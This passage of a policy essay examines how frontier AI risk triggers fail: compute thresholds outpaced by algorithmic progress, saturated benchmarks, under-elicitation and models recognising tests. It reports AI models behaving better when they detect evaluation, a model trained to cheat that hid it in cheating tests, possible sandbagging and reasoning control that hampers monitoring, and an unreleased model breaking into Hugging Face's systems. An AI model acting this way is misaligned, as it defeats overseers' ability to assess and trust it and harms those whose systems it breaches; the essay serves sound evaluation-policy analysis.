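Investigators work backwards from a disaster, so they know which of many warnings to look for. TEPCO's 15-metre figure was one of several trial calculations, and in 2009 nothing marked it as the right one. Oliver Letwin, a former minister responsible for resilience, told the Covid-19 inquiry that "fore-knowledge is never complete: surprises occur".

It is fairer to judge each organisation by what it could have concluded from the information it had. By that standard, Silicon Valley Bank did worst, because its managers could see that the modelled risk had fallen while the bonds and deposits stayed the same. Boeing knew that MCAS depended on a sensor and could have simulated a faulty one. TEPCO faced a real scientific disagreement, but it could have protected its generators from water without settling it. The British case is the most debatable. Experts across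 the Western world agreed that influenza was the main threat, and it takes some hindsight to be confident that a coronavirus deserved a third entry ahead of all the other candidates.

Selection is a bigger problem, because a register that works doesn't lead to an inquiry. Cases like these can therefore show how registers fail but not how often. The same inquiries also record some successes. The 2011 earthquake or tsunami affected four other nuclear plants on the Japanese coast, and operators safely shut down all their running reactors. Fukushima's buildings withstood shaking well beyond what their designers had planned for, and the IAEA reported no sign of notable damage to safety equipment from it. The Joint Authorities Technical Review counted one fatal airliner crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights worldwide over five years, and one passenger death on US airlines in more than a decade.

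These successes make the patterns weaker as predictors. Boeing made the same assumptions about pilots for every type of aircraft it built, so those assumptions alone are not enough to predict a crash. Almost any large organisation has an incomplete list of risks and has revised a model at a convenient moment. The patterns are more useful for deciding where to look for a false premise than as evidence that a framework contains one.

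The other three industries also had long records of accidents and near misses. Airline investigators could compare MCAS with the Air France crash, and bank supervisors could learn from centuries of runs. Frontier AI developers have had only a few years to build such a record, and their models change every few months.

Even a long record can mislead people about rare events. Britain's 3% came from three pandemics in a hundred years. If pandemics occur at random at a steady rate, a count of three is compatible, at the usual 95% level of confidence, with anything from about 0.6% to about 9% a year. With no events at all, the data say still less. The chance of seeing none in *n* years, when the true rate is *r* a year, is

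e^(−*rn*).

The probability of seeing no catastrophe in *n* years falls to 5% when the annual rate *r* is about 3/*n*. Three years without a catastrophe would therefore rule out only rates above roughly one a year. The absence of disasters since the first frameworks appeared in 2023 is weak evidence that the risk is low, and an AI company has little data with which to check the likelihoods in its own risk assessments.

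Two differences make the AI case harder. An AI model may behave differently because someone is testing it, whereas the tsunami that Fukushima's engineers underestimated would have been the same height whatever they had calculated. Silicon Valley Bank is a closer comparison, because its risk depended on customers who could read the bank's announcement and act on it. Outside regulators also had legal authority over the reactors, the aircraft and the bank, even if they used it poorly, whereas the companies that write safety frameworks mostly decide for themselves whether a trigger has gone off.

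## What if dangerous capability arrives without a large training run?

Regulators and AI companies have often treated the size of a training run as an early warning of danger. A large run takes months and very expensive hardware, and the developer has to plan in advance how much compute to use. If dangerous abilities appeared only above a certain amount of training compute, a government could watch the few companies able to pay for it and leave everyone else alone.

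Scaling laws, which are measured relationships between a model's training compute and its performance, support this idea. They show that using more compute with the same methods produces a more capable model. But developers can also get a more capable model without using more compute. Scaling laws don't rule this out, and a compute trigger relies on it not happening. How well a trigger works therefore depends on how quickly capability grows without added compute. By 2026, this growth had gone far enough that most of one leading company's new models fell below California's legal threshold.

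### Rules that count operations

For a standard language model, a developer can estimate training compute in advance with a simple formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

Meta trained its largest Llama 3.1 model on about 15.6 trillion tokens, the word fragments a model learns from. The model has 405 billion parameters, or adjustable numbers, so training it took roughly 3.8 × 10^25 operations.

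That is above the threshold of 10^25 training operations in the EU AI Act but below the 10^26 in SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act. The EU act presumes that a general-purpose model above its threshold poses "systemic risk", and the developer must then test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. California's figure had already appeared in a US executive order of October 2023. Under SB 53, anyone who has trained a model above the threshold, or started to, is a "frontier developer" and must publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified frontier model, according to the National Law Review. The heaviest duties fall on frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. New York and Illinois have also enacted frontier AI laws, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

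Anthropic and Google DeepMind used a more refined measure, effective compute, in their early frameworks. Anthropic defined it by performance. If a new pretrained model does as well on relevant tasks as the old one would have done with four times the training compute, effective compute has risen fourfold, however many operations the developer used. Anthropic's 2024 rule, still in force in 2025, was to evaluate models after a fourfold rise or six months of later improvements. Under its May 2024 framework, DeepMind aimed to evaluate its models after every sixfold rise in effective compute and every three months of progress in fine-tuning (further training that adapts a finished model).

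The difference between raw and effective compute can be large. In its current policy, Anthropic gives the example of a year in which compute triples and methods become three times as efficient, for a ninefold "effective scaleup". At that pace, effective compute quadruples in about seven and a half months, while raw compute takes 15 months.

Neither company still uses effective compute to decide when to reassess a model. The law still uses a plain count of compute, and OpenAI's compliance framework does too because of the law.

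### What the count leaves out

Better algorithms are the simplest way for a model to gain dangerous capabilities while staying below a threshold based on training operations. In a "mixture of experts" model, for example, each token passes through only some of the parameters, so the developer can build a larger model with the same number of operations. Cleaner data and better training procedures also let developers get more capability from each operation. Every developer wants to get more from its hardware, so a model can stay below the threshold without anyone intending to avoid a rule.

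After pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, developers can use reinforcement learning to make it more capable. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, were about equally good at predicting text after pretraining but had capability scores of 127 and 149, and that much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Both the EU and California count the operations used in reinforcement learning, but they do not adjust for how much more capability a developer may get from each operation.

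A finished model can also do more if it has more computation to spend on each answer. It can reason at greater length, or make many attempts and keep the best. If a model solves a task with probability *p* on each try, and its attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* tries is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

A model that succeeds 2% of the time has about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. Repeated attempts help an attacker most when success is easy to recognise, as when code either breaks into a computer or doesn't. The training compute is the same whether the model makes one attempt or a thousand.

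Tools and scaffolding can also add dangerous capability without a large training run. Scaffolding is the software around a model that lets it search the web, run programs, keep notes and return to a task after a mistake. A few engineers may be able to write it in a few weeks, and it can turn a model that gives advice about an attack into one that carries it out.

The last route is distillation, training one model, the "student", on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". The teacher answers a large number of questions, often with its reasoning written out, and the student learns to produce similar answers. This takes little compute because the teacher's outputs already show what a good answer looks like. Companies use distillation to make smaller versions of their own models, and outsiders can use it to imitate models they don't own. The student may nearly match the teacher on the tasks it was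 trained on, with a training run many times smaller.

The three rules deal with these routes differently:

| Source of capability | EU AI Act (10^25) | California SB 53 (10^26) | Anthropic's 2024 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better pretraining methods | Not counted | Not counted | Counted, as effective compute |
| Reinforcement learning | Operations counted, efficiency ignored | Operations counted, efficiency ignored | Covered by the six-month clock |
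| More computation per answer | Not counted | Not counted | Covered by the six-month clock |
| Tools and scaffolding | Not counted | Not counted | Covered by the six-month clock |
| Distillation | Student's training and the generation of its data count; the Act does not mention the teacher's own training | Student's training counts; the law does not mention the teacher's | Counted if the gain appears in pretraining, otherwise covered by the clock |

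Anthropic's rule covered the most, but it relied on calendar time because Anthropic had no metric for the effect of later improvements. Anthropic also called the measurement of effective compute itself "an open research question". Calendar time works tolerably well if improvements arrive at a steady pace. If a single new technique had doubled a model's abilities in a month, however, another five months could have passed before an assessment, unless the executive in charge of the policy used his discretion to order one sooner.

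### How quickly a threshold goes out of date

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known recent attempt to measure the effect of better methods. The first problem was that individual tests don't stay useful long enough to show a trend, because a test that challenges this year's models was far too hard for those of three years ago and will be trivial for next year's. The paper therefore fits a statistical model to 1,324 results from 179 AI models on 38 tests, placing the AI models and the tests on one scale. An AI model scores 50% on a test when its capability equals the test's difficulty, and its score rises along an S-shaped curve as its capability increases.

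The next step was to separate the contribution of compute from that of methods. Ho and colleagues wrote a model's capability *C* as

*C* = *k* log *F* + *b*,

where *F* is training compute, *k* is the gain in capability from more compute, and *b* is the quality of the methods. To find *k*, they needed models that differed in compute and shared the same methods and data. Three generations of Meta's Llama models met that condition, with four models in each, and gave an average *k* of 0.168. Among the most capable models of their time, *b* had been rising by 0.297 a year. A developer could therefore reach the same capability each year with less compute, by a factor of

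e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6.

At sixfold a year, the compute needed for a fixed capability falls tenfold in

log 10 / log 6 ≈ 1.29 years,

or about 15 months. If some dangerous ability took 10^26 operations in January 2026, it would take about 10^25 in April 2027 and 10^24 in the summer of 2028. California's threshold would have caught the first of these models and missed the second. The EU's would catch the second, just about, and miss the third.

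These dates are much less certain than the arithmetic makes them look. The first two Llama generations imply gains of four- or fivefold a year, but Llama 3.1 implies twentyfold, and Ho and colleagues do not know why. Their full range runs from no gain, in which case a tenfold fall never happens, to fiftyfold, in which case it takes seven months. For the models with the best methods, whatever their size, the central estimate rose to ninefold, with a range from 3 to 40. The calculation also assumes that better methods help equally at every scale, which they had too little data to check. It is limited, too, by the tests it relies on, which lean towards mathematics and reasoning and provide little direct evidence about weapons or hacking.

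The sixfold figure may be too low for the present purpose because Ho and colleagues left out distilled models, whose abilities depend partly on the compute that went into their teacher models. Leaving them out makes sense in a study of algorithms, but distilled models are among those most likely to fall below a legal threshold.

The same equation gives a rough estimate of the training compute needed to match the improvement from GPT-4o to o3. The two models are 0.74 apart on Ho and colleagues' scale, with o3 on its highest setting for reasoning effort. Closing that gap with training compute alone would have taken about 80 times as much as GPT-4o used. The estimate ranges from 40 to nearly 500 times depending on which Llama generation supplies *k*, and it is doubtful that a value from Llama applies to OpenAI's models. But even a 40-fold increase is enough to take a model from well below California's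 threshold to well above it.

The trend is not smooth either. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on a later version of the same scale began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024. The change roughly coincided with the spread of reasoning models, which rely on reinforcement learning and longer answers. If a legislator had set a threshold based on the trend measured in 2023, it would soon have been out of date.

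### Most of the Claude models of 2026

Legislators and lawyers had expected the opposite problem. In October 2025 the law firm Orrick warned in *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) that more models could cross California's compute threshold over time, bringing more developers under the law. In early 2025 Anthropic told the writer Ethan Mollick that Claude 3.7 Sonnet would not count as a 10^26 model but that future ones would be much bigger, according to a note reproduced by the blogger Simon Willison.

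On 4 December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10^26 operations. Some of these models advanced the frontier, and many used considerably less compute than that. Public estimates of training compute had typically been too high. Kaplan (2026) wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years, although compute was still "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

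The figure includes reinforcement learning, as Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish clarified in a post cited in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). So omitting this second stage of training does not explain why the models fell under the line. But the statement includes the word "most", which, as Vladimir Nesov pointed out in the same discussion, leaves room for Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, to have used more.

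If at least one of Anthropic's models crossed the compute threshold, Anthropic is a frontier developer and California requires it to have a safety framework, whatever the size of its other models. But the law requires transparency reports only for frontier models. Anthropic could release a model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations, below the threshold, without a report, even if it were more capable than any earlier model. Anthropic publishes safety information about its models anyway, under its own policy, but a developer without such a policy could legally publish none.

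Reliance on a training-compute threshold may already have kept one incident from being reportable. When an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face's systems, California said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). McCandlish blames reliance on the 10^26 FLOP training-compute threshold, according to a Chinese news report (IT之家, 2026, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*). That may not have been the only obstacle, because SB 53 also defines reportable incidents partly by their consequences, such as death or injury, and the break-in caused neither.

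backslashN sees the disclosure as bad news for most proposed international agreements that rely on verifying compute. Some of those proposals would have inspectors monitor every computing cluster large enough to train a dangerous model, and would let knowledge of better algorithms spread freely because nobody could use it without such a cluster. If the necessary cluster keeps shrinking, the inspectors have more and more sites to find.

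### Why keep a compute threshold at all?

A compute threshold has practical advantages that are hard to get any other way. SB 53 requires the California Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year. Under Public.law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, the department must consider whether developers can tell before training if the law covers them, whether the rule is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. A compute threshold does well on the first two. The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* also credits the compute and revenue tests with giving the law a clear and narrow scope, but says the definition of a frontier model could be improved.

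Compute thresholds are harder to verify than they seem, because AI companies usually keep their training compute secret for competitive reasons. Outside estimates for Claude were wrong until Anthropic corrected them. A regulator with legal powers could demand the records, but it would first have to suspect that a model exceeded the threshold.

Defenders also say that the threshold is only a first filter for deciding which models deserve a closer look. The EU AI Act largely works this way. A developer can argue that a model above the line does not pose systemic risk, and the European Commission can designate one below it after considering its abilities and how many people use it. SB 53 has no way to bring in a model below its threshold. An earlier version covered models under the compute threshold, but amendments removed them, according to an analysis by California's Assembly Privacy and Consumer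 Protection Committee (2025). Wrongly including a model creates some paperwork for its developer, but a model that is wrongly excluded gets no closer look unless the law provides another way to cover it.

The simplest repair is to lower the compute threshold. Since June 2026 Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 for models from large developers, IT之家 reports. McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals, because he believes it trains more efficiently. That counts in the proposal's favour, since companies seldom ask for rules that affect them most. But if training efficiency improves sixfold a year, it would offset a tenfold cut in about 15 months. The state would then have to cut the threshold again, and each cut would cover more ordinary models from developers with nothing dangerous to report.

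Governments also have to notice when a threshold needs lowering. The EU lets the Commission amend its thresholds to reflect better algorithms. An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have let the attorney general adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation, but lawmakers replaced this power with an annual report of recommendations, according to the committee's analysis. California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* lists the first report as due by 1 January 2027. The California Department of Technology said on its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page that it would review only comments received before 1 June 2026, six months before Kaplan's disclosure. Any change then needs a new law. An automatic formula would be faster, but nobody knows what formula to use. Ho and colleagues' estimates imply that the right threshold after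 two years could be the same as today's or 2,500 times lower.

Another possibility is to track pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Loss falls when methods improve, even if compute stays the same. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that companies agree on limits based partly on loss and commit not to cross them until they can better understand and monitor their models. He also published the loss of 13 OpenAI models, measured on the company's own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that this loss has fallen about seven times faster since February 2026 than in the years before. Counting operations would miss any part of that acceleration that came from better methods.

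Kaplan points out that a limit on loss would miss capability gained through reinforcement learning, because loss does not depend on it. GPT-4o and o3 would have looked much the same by this measure. A limit would also give companies a reason to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which brings its own alignment problems. A developer could cheat by training a model that is bad at predicting ordinary text but could still be extremely capable. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give the example of a model trained never to use the letter Z. They still think a limit on loss would do some good alongside other measures.

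Adding a test of company size can help or do nothing, depending on how the law combines it with compute. SB 53's heaviest duties apply only to developers with both a model above the 10^26 compute threshold and more than $500 million in revenue, up from $100 million in an earlier draft. Requiring both can only reduce the number of developers covered. If size alone were enough, and large AI companies had to report on all their significant models, the law would cover Claude models below 10^26. It would still miss small companies that use efficient methods or distil from a strong model. Revenue is also measured over the previous calendar year, and an AI start-up may grow tenfold before that figure catches up. The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 addressed distillation more directly. It covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the distilled model's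 compute cost more than $5 million, though a regulator would still have to identify the original model.

The remaining repair is to base the trigger on what a model can do, however its developer made it. Only this repair covers all five routes, provided that the tests allow the model tools, repeated attempts and plenty of time to reason. It gives up most of the advantages of counting compute, because nobody can test a model before training it and outsiders cannot easily repeat the tests. It also works only if tests can still tell a dangerous model from a safe one.

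## What if tests can no longer show that a threshold has been crossed?

A trigger based on what a model can do relies on dangerous abilities showing up in tests and on the tested model behaving like the one people go on to use. If either condition fails, the tests may never show that a threshold has been crossed.

By late 2026 there was good reason to doubt both parts. The best models had reached the top of several tests that companies relied on, and some models could detect when they were being tested. Developers responded by building harder tests and relying more on judgement.

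### From a sentence to a score

Companies write capability thresholds in words, so they have to choose tasks to represent the danger and decide what score on each would be cause for concern.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with stricter and looser safeguards, gives an example. Anthropic ran three kinds of automated test for its known-weapons threshold, which concerns help for people with basic scientific training. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, above the mark of 0.80 that Anthropic had set. On virology questions that include images, it scored 0.58, above the mark of 0.221, which was the experts' average. The third test measured whether a model could design DNA that gets past the screening used by gene-synthesis companies. To reach even "low concern", a model had to meet all five criteria for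 all ten pathogens, and Mythos 5.1 met all five for one pathogen. Anthropic concluded that the model may have crossed the threshold, and applied the safeguards it already used for earlier models.

A test score can also be a poor measure of the ability that a threshold describes. Anthropic plans to drop the DNA test because it doubts that a high score means a design would work in a laboratory. The automatic grader may pass some designs that would fail and reject some that would work.

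An uncertain result sets off a safeguard only under a "cannot rule out" standard like the one OpenAI used for Astra. Suppose that a score of *c* would indicate danger, and that a model scores *s* with a margin of error *e*. If the company must show that the model is dangerous before it acts, the safeguard comes into force only when

*s* − *e* > *c*.

If the company must rule the danger out, it can do without the safeguard only when

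*s* + *e* < *c*.

With a precise test, the two rules nearly always agree. As the test gets worse, *e* grows and the rules disagree more often, so a company following the rule-out standard has to be more cautious. But this depends on the company admitting how large *e* is, and it can't calculate *e* when the doubt is about whether the test measures the right thing.

### The decision on Claude Opus 4

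Anthropic applied the rule-out standard in May 2025, more than a year before OpenAI did so with Astra. According to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic's previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had not needed the ASL-3 protections, but the company had started preparing them for later models.

The main evidence on the new model, Claude Opus 4, came from an uplift trial, which measures how much better people do at a task with a model's help. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes the design. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, and another group also had Claude without its safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans.

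*Primers • Claude 4* reports that the control group scored 25% on average and the group with Opus 4 scored 63%, an uplift of 2.53 times. This was below the 2.8 times that Anthropic had set as the limit of acceptable risk, but the trial was too small to show whether the true uplift was above or below that limit. Each group's score had a margin of 13 percentage points. In the extreme cases, where both scores were off by that much in opposite directions, the true ratio would be as low as 50/38, about 1.3, or as high as 76/12, about 6.3.

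Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* quotes Anthropic's conclusion that "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible" for Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* explains that its policy let it apply a higher standard than it was sure a model needed. Anthropic reported at the time that it released Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections and the weaker Claude Sonnet 4, which had an uplift of 1.70 times, under the ordinary ASL-2 protections.

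Epoch AI asked whether the tests supported this decision. They were weak evidence of danger, since a written plan is a long way from a weapon. Under the rule-out standard, though, Anthropic had reason to act because the evidence was inconclusive. The decision was also easier because the protections were ready. It would have been much harder if acting on its doubts had meant holding the model back for six months.

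In a September 2026 test of running online influence campaigns, a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored in the range that Anthropic associates with a higher tier of harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test seemed too easy for current models and used simulated people as targets. Both criticisms are fair, but under a strict rule-out standard, an inconclusive result would have the same effect as a high one.

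### When the best models get full marks

A test is saturated when models score so high that it can no longer measure gains. Ho and colleagues point out that a very good model and an extremely good one then look the same. On Cybench, a test of hacking skill, the best score rose from 12.5% to 100% in about two years, and Anthropic declared the test "no longer useful" for tracking progress, AI World reports. In one of Anthropic's newer tests, models try to turn known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 131 of 250 attempts and Mythos 5.1 in 245, so the successor to Mythos 5.1 can gain at most five more successes.

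Tests designed to be too hard for the best models can become outdated just as quickly. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, people could solve all its environments and leading models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup. ARC-AGI-3 does not measure dangerous abilities, but a company that had built a comparable test for a dangerous ability in March might have needed a new one by the end of the year.

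Some tests last longer. GPQA, a set of difficult science questions from late 2023, stayed useful for about two years, according to Epoch AI's *Are AI Benchmarks Doomed*, even though reasoning models arrived during that time. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* is more pessimistic. It says that tests take so long to make that models may saturate them before they are finished. It predicts that if progress continues at its current rate, by mid-2027 no test from 2026 or earlier will be able to rule out dangerous capabilities.

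If a test were as hard as the dangerous task itself, a model that saturated it would set off the trigger. Most tests are easier than that, because nobody can ask a model to make a real weapon or run a laboratory for a year. When a model fails one of these easier tests, the company has good evidence that the model cannot do the dangerous task. Once a model saturates the test, the company loses that evidence but still has no proof that the model is dangerous.

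### A survey of 16 people, and the test that followed

Anthropic reached this point with its threshold for automated research in February 2026. Its *Risk Report* (2026) judged Claude Opus 4.6, then the company's most capable model, to be far from fully automating research in key fields, and rated the risk as very low. Anthropic had also written in its policy updates that confidently ruling out that a model had crossed the threshold was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

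Opus 4.6 had saturated most of the tests, so the judgement about whether it had crossed the threshold rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff. The main question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Anthropic reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found several problems with the survey. The most reassuring answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so people who put the chance at 2% and at 45% would have ticked the same box. In a heading, the company told respondents that it wanted to understand capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR also doubted, because of its own trials with software developers, that people can judge how much AI affects their work.

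Five of the 16 had at first given a less reassuring answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been thinking of a different threshold or had since lowered their view of the model's prospects. METR saw only summaries of these conversations but had no reason to think Anthropic pressed anyone hard. But the company followed up only on the worrying answers, much as TEPCO sent only its alarming tsunami estimate for further review. One of the five never directly answered the question, so the published claim about "none of the participants" was inaccurate.

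METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but found the report's evidence inadequate to establish this. METR based its view on its own evaluations and on months of public use in which nobody credibly reported that the model had automated a field of research. This is decent evidence about Opus 4.6, but the record of public use could exist only after the release, and a trigger has to go off sooner.

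By August Anthropic had a new test, CoBench, made from problems its engineers had solved. The model gets a snapshot of the company's code, logs, internal messages and documents from a past date, and must find the root cause of a fault. Another model then grades the answer against the cause the engineers identified, which the snapshot does not contain. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score at least 85%, and potentially much more.

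No model has come close to that. According to *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi, Claude Mythos 5 scored 50.3% in Anthropic's August assessment, the earlier Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, and Model 2, which Anthropic uses internally and does not plan to release, scored 62.8%.

CoBench is a clear improvement on asking people for their impressions because it uses real work with known answers. But it tests only diagnosis and leaves out other parts of research, such as choosing a good experiment. The 85% figure is Anthropic's own estimate. The company also removed problems that Mythos Preview could already solve reliably. This makes it easier to measure further improvement, but it lowers Mythos Preview's score in particular and may exaggerate Model 2's lead.

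Small differences in CoBench scores mean little. Mythos 5.1 scored slightly below Opus 5, although staff found it somewhat more useful for this kind of work. Anthropic suggests that Mythos 5.1 may have scored lower simply because it runs shorter investigations. In September, the company still gave most weight to its staff's daily experience of the model, and the model did not seem close to replacing them. Anthropic was less confident than in earlier reports that the risk was low, partly because its most concrete tests had saturated.

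### Weak attempts and old versions

A test can also give too low a score, even when models are far from the maximum, because the testers fail to get the best out of the model, which researchers call under-elicitation. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* compared the same models on the same programming tasks with different software around them. OpenAI's models scored higher with the company's own coding tool than with a plain command line, by about 4 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 25 for GPT-5. Developers don't always get the best result from their own models either. The Center for AI Safety measured 56.7% for Opus 4.6, while Anthropic had reported 53.4%.

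The choice of test setup can decide whether a trigger goes off. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, but 70.3% with a different setup. If a company had set its threshold at 85%, the model would have crossed it only with the adapted setup.

Anthropic calls drawing out a model's full scientific usefulness "challenging and error-prone", even for experienced researchers. Three chemistry experts rated the help they got from Mythos 5.1 on a scale from 0 to 4. Two rated it as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and the third gave it 0, meaning it was no more useful than a textbook or a simple web search. The ratings may differ partly because of how the experts used the model. Skilful users matter most for a safety threshold, and a released model has far more of them than any test does. METR had ten business days of access to Mythos 5.1 for testing,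 whereas customers can keep finding better ways to use it for months.

A model may also change between testing and use. Anthropic's final models refuse many weapons-related requests, so its outside experts mostly tested an earlier version of Mythos 5.1 that had not been trained to refuse them. They found that it rarely had new ideas, showed poor strategic judgement and made errors that only a specialist would catch. These weaknesses were Anthropic's main reason for deciding that the model had not crossed the threshold for novel weapons. Yet the company suspects that they were more pronounced in the earlier version than in the released model. It saw similar weaknesses in the final model, but says that the difference between the versions modestly reduces its confidence.

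Reviews before internal use rely even more on old evidence. Anthropic now reviews a powerful model before staff use it widely, which is an improvement on waiting for release. But according to thezvi, the review is much shorter, and most or all of its evidence comes from earlier versions of the model. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that Model 2 had not gone through the full set of pre-deployment tests. Anthropic first used it in places with stronger controls. This was sensible because scores from an earlier version are closer to a minimum than an estimate of what the newer one can do.

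Outside testers have the opposite problem, because they may get a model with its safeguards on. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several organisations could not fully evaluate Claude Fable 5 because it refused some of their prompts or passed them to a weaker model. Their scores measured what the public could use, but could not show how capable the underlying model was.

### Models that recognise a test

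Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, undermines the assumption that behaviour in a test predicts behaviour elsewhere. It is now common enough that Anthropic addressed it in both of its 2026 Risk Reports as a limit on its alignment tests, which look for harmful tendencies. In the August report, Anthropic concluded that evaluation awareness only partly undermines these tests.

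In one experiment from that report, researchers trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to pursue high scores by cheating. When they presented a programming task as a test for cheating, the model cheated much less and often reasoned that honesty was the desired behaviour in that test. Presenting the task this way made little difference to the model before this training. Because the researchers deliberately trained the model to cheat, the experiment cannot show how often ordinary models behave this way.

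Models do not always write down that they suspect a test, so counting the times they mention one will underestimate how often they suspect it. *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2* reports that Anthropic could alter the model's internal activity so that it mentioned its suspicions less, but this reduced the awareness itself much less. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which also covered Opus 4.6, raised the worry that this awareness might weaken the alignment assessment, according to PulseAugur's *METR finds Anthropic's Claude Opus sabotage risk low but urges deeper analysis*.

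How much a clean result is worth depends on how a dangerous model would behave. If such a model recognises the tests and behaves well with probability *a*, and the tests otherwise miss it with probability *m*, then its chance of passing is

*a* + (1 − *a*)*m*.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model has a 2% chance of being dangerously misaligned, that the tests miss one in ten such models when they don't recognise the test, and that safe models always pass. If dangerous models never recognise a test, a clean result lowers the chance of danger to about 0.2%. If they recognise tests 80% of the time and always pass when they do, the chance falls only to about 1.6%.

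Anthropic and its critics disagree mainly about *a*. thezvi argues that awareness does the most damage if a model is dangerously misaligned, since that model has a reason to hide its misalignment. Companies can study *a* in ordinary models, or in models they have deliberately made misaligned, but the value that matters is the one for a dangerously misaligned model they hope they haven't built.

Tests of ability are less affected by models recognising that they are being tested, because this changes the score only if the model also holds back. Anthropic found no case of deliberate underperformance when it monitored Mythos 5.1 in internal use. But the model is among the best Anthropic has tested at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, which the company takes as weak evidence that it may be harder to monitor.

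### What could replace the tests?

Expert judgement can cover abilities that no test measures, and it does not saturate as a fixed set of questions does. But it is reliable only if experts can foresee what a skilled and persistent user would achieve, and would say so even if the answer were inconvenient. Anthropic's survey gave reasons to doubt both. Outside experts have less of a stake in the answer, but there are few of them, and they can disagree widely, as the three chemists did.

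Judgement is hardest when the evidence is mixed. Anthropic had teams of biologists and AI specialists spend 16 hours planning a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. The teams with plant disease specialists scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and the best team of generalists beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model. This seems to be some evidence that the model can replace scarce expertise, which is what the novel-weapons threshold is about. Anthropic agreed that the generalists had largely matched the specialists in this exercise, but judged that the model's weaknesses kept it below the threshold. Either reading is defensible, because there were only five teams and the specialists were not required to be among the few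 hundred best in the world.

Uplift trials test the risk more directly because they measure what people can do with a model. Relying on them means assuming that the participants resemble the people who might cause harm, and that results after two days predict what would happen after months. The trials are also slow and expensive. In July 2025, none of the six other companies in the Future of Life Institute's comparison had a trial like Anthropic's, and Anthropic may now skip such trials for models that do not advance the frontier.

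When a trial reports uplift as a ratio, the result also has an upper limit. Scores cannot exceed 100%, so if the control group scores 25%, the uplift cannot exceed four times. If the control group scored above about 36%, as it might when ordinary search tools improve, even a perfect score with the model would fall short of 2.8 times, and the trigger could never go off. Reporting the absolute scores as well would reveal this problem, and larger groups would narrow the margin of error.

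Monitoring real use avoids the artificiality of a test. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) uses cases of misuse from December 2025 to August 2026 to try to estimate how much faster, more widely and more deeply attackers could operate with the company's models. Such an estimate depends on the company being able to see the misuse and work out what the attackers would have managed without AI. Relying on monitoring also assumes that small harms come before large ones. That is reasonable for fraud and most hacking, where a company can learn from early cases, but not for a pandemic weapon, because the first successful case could be catastrophic.

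A company can also strengthen its safeguards without settling whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic restricted access to more kinds of biological research with Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1, although it had determined that neither model met the novel-weapons threshold. The exact test score matters less under this approach, but the approach works only where a suitable safeguard exists. For automated research, Anthropic's plans include much stronger security and a complete, AI-checked record of its critical development work. In August, thezvi judged that the company was not close to having all its planned measures in place.

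## What if the harm happens before a model is released?

A company has to run a model to learn what it can do. Companies usually test a model's hacking skill without the safeguards they give customers, because refusals and filters would hide some of that skill. The model is therefore most dangerous during these tests, before anyone has compared its score with a threshold.

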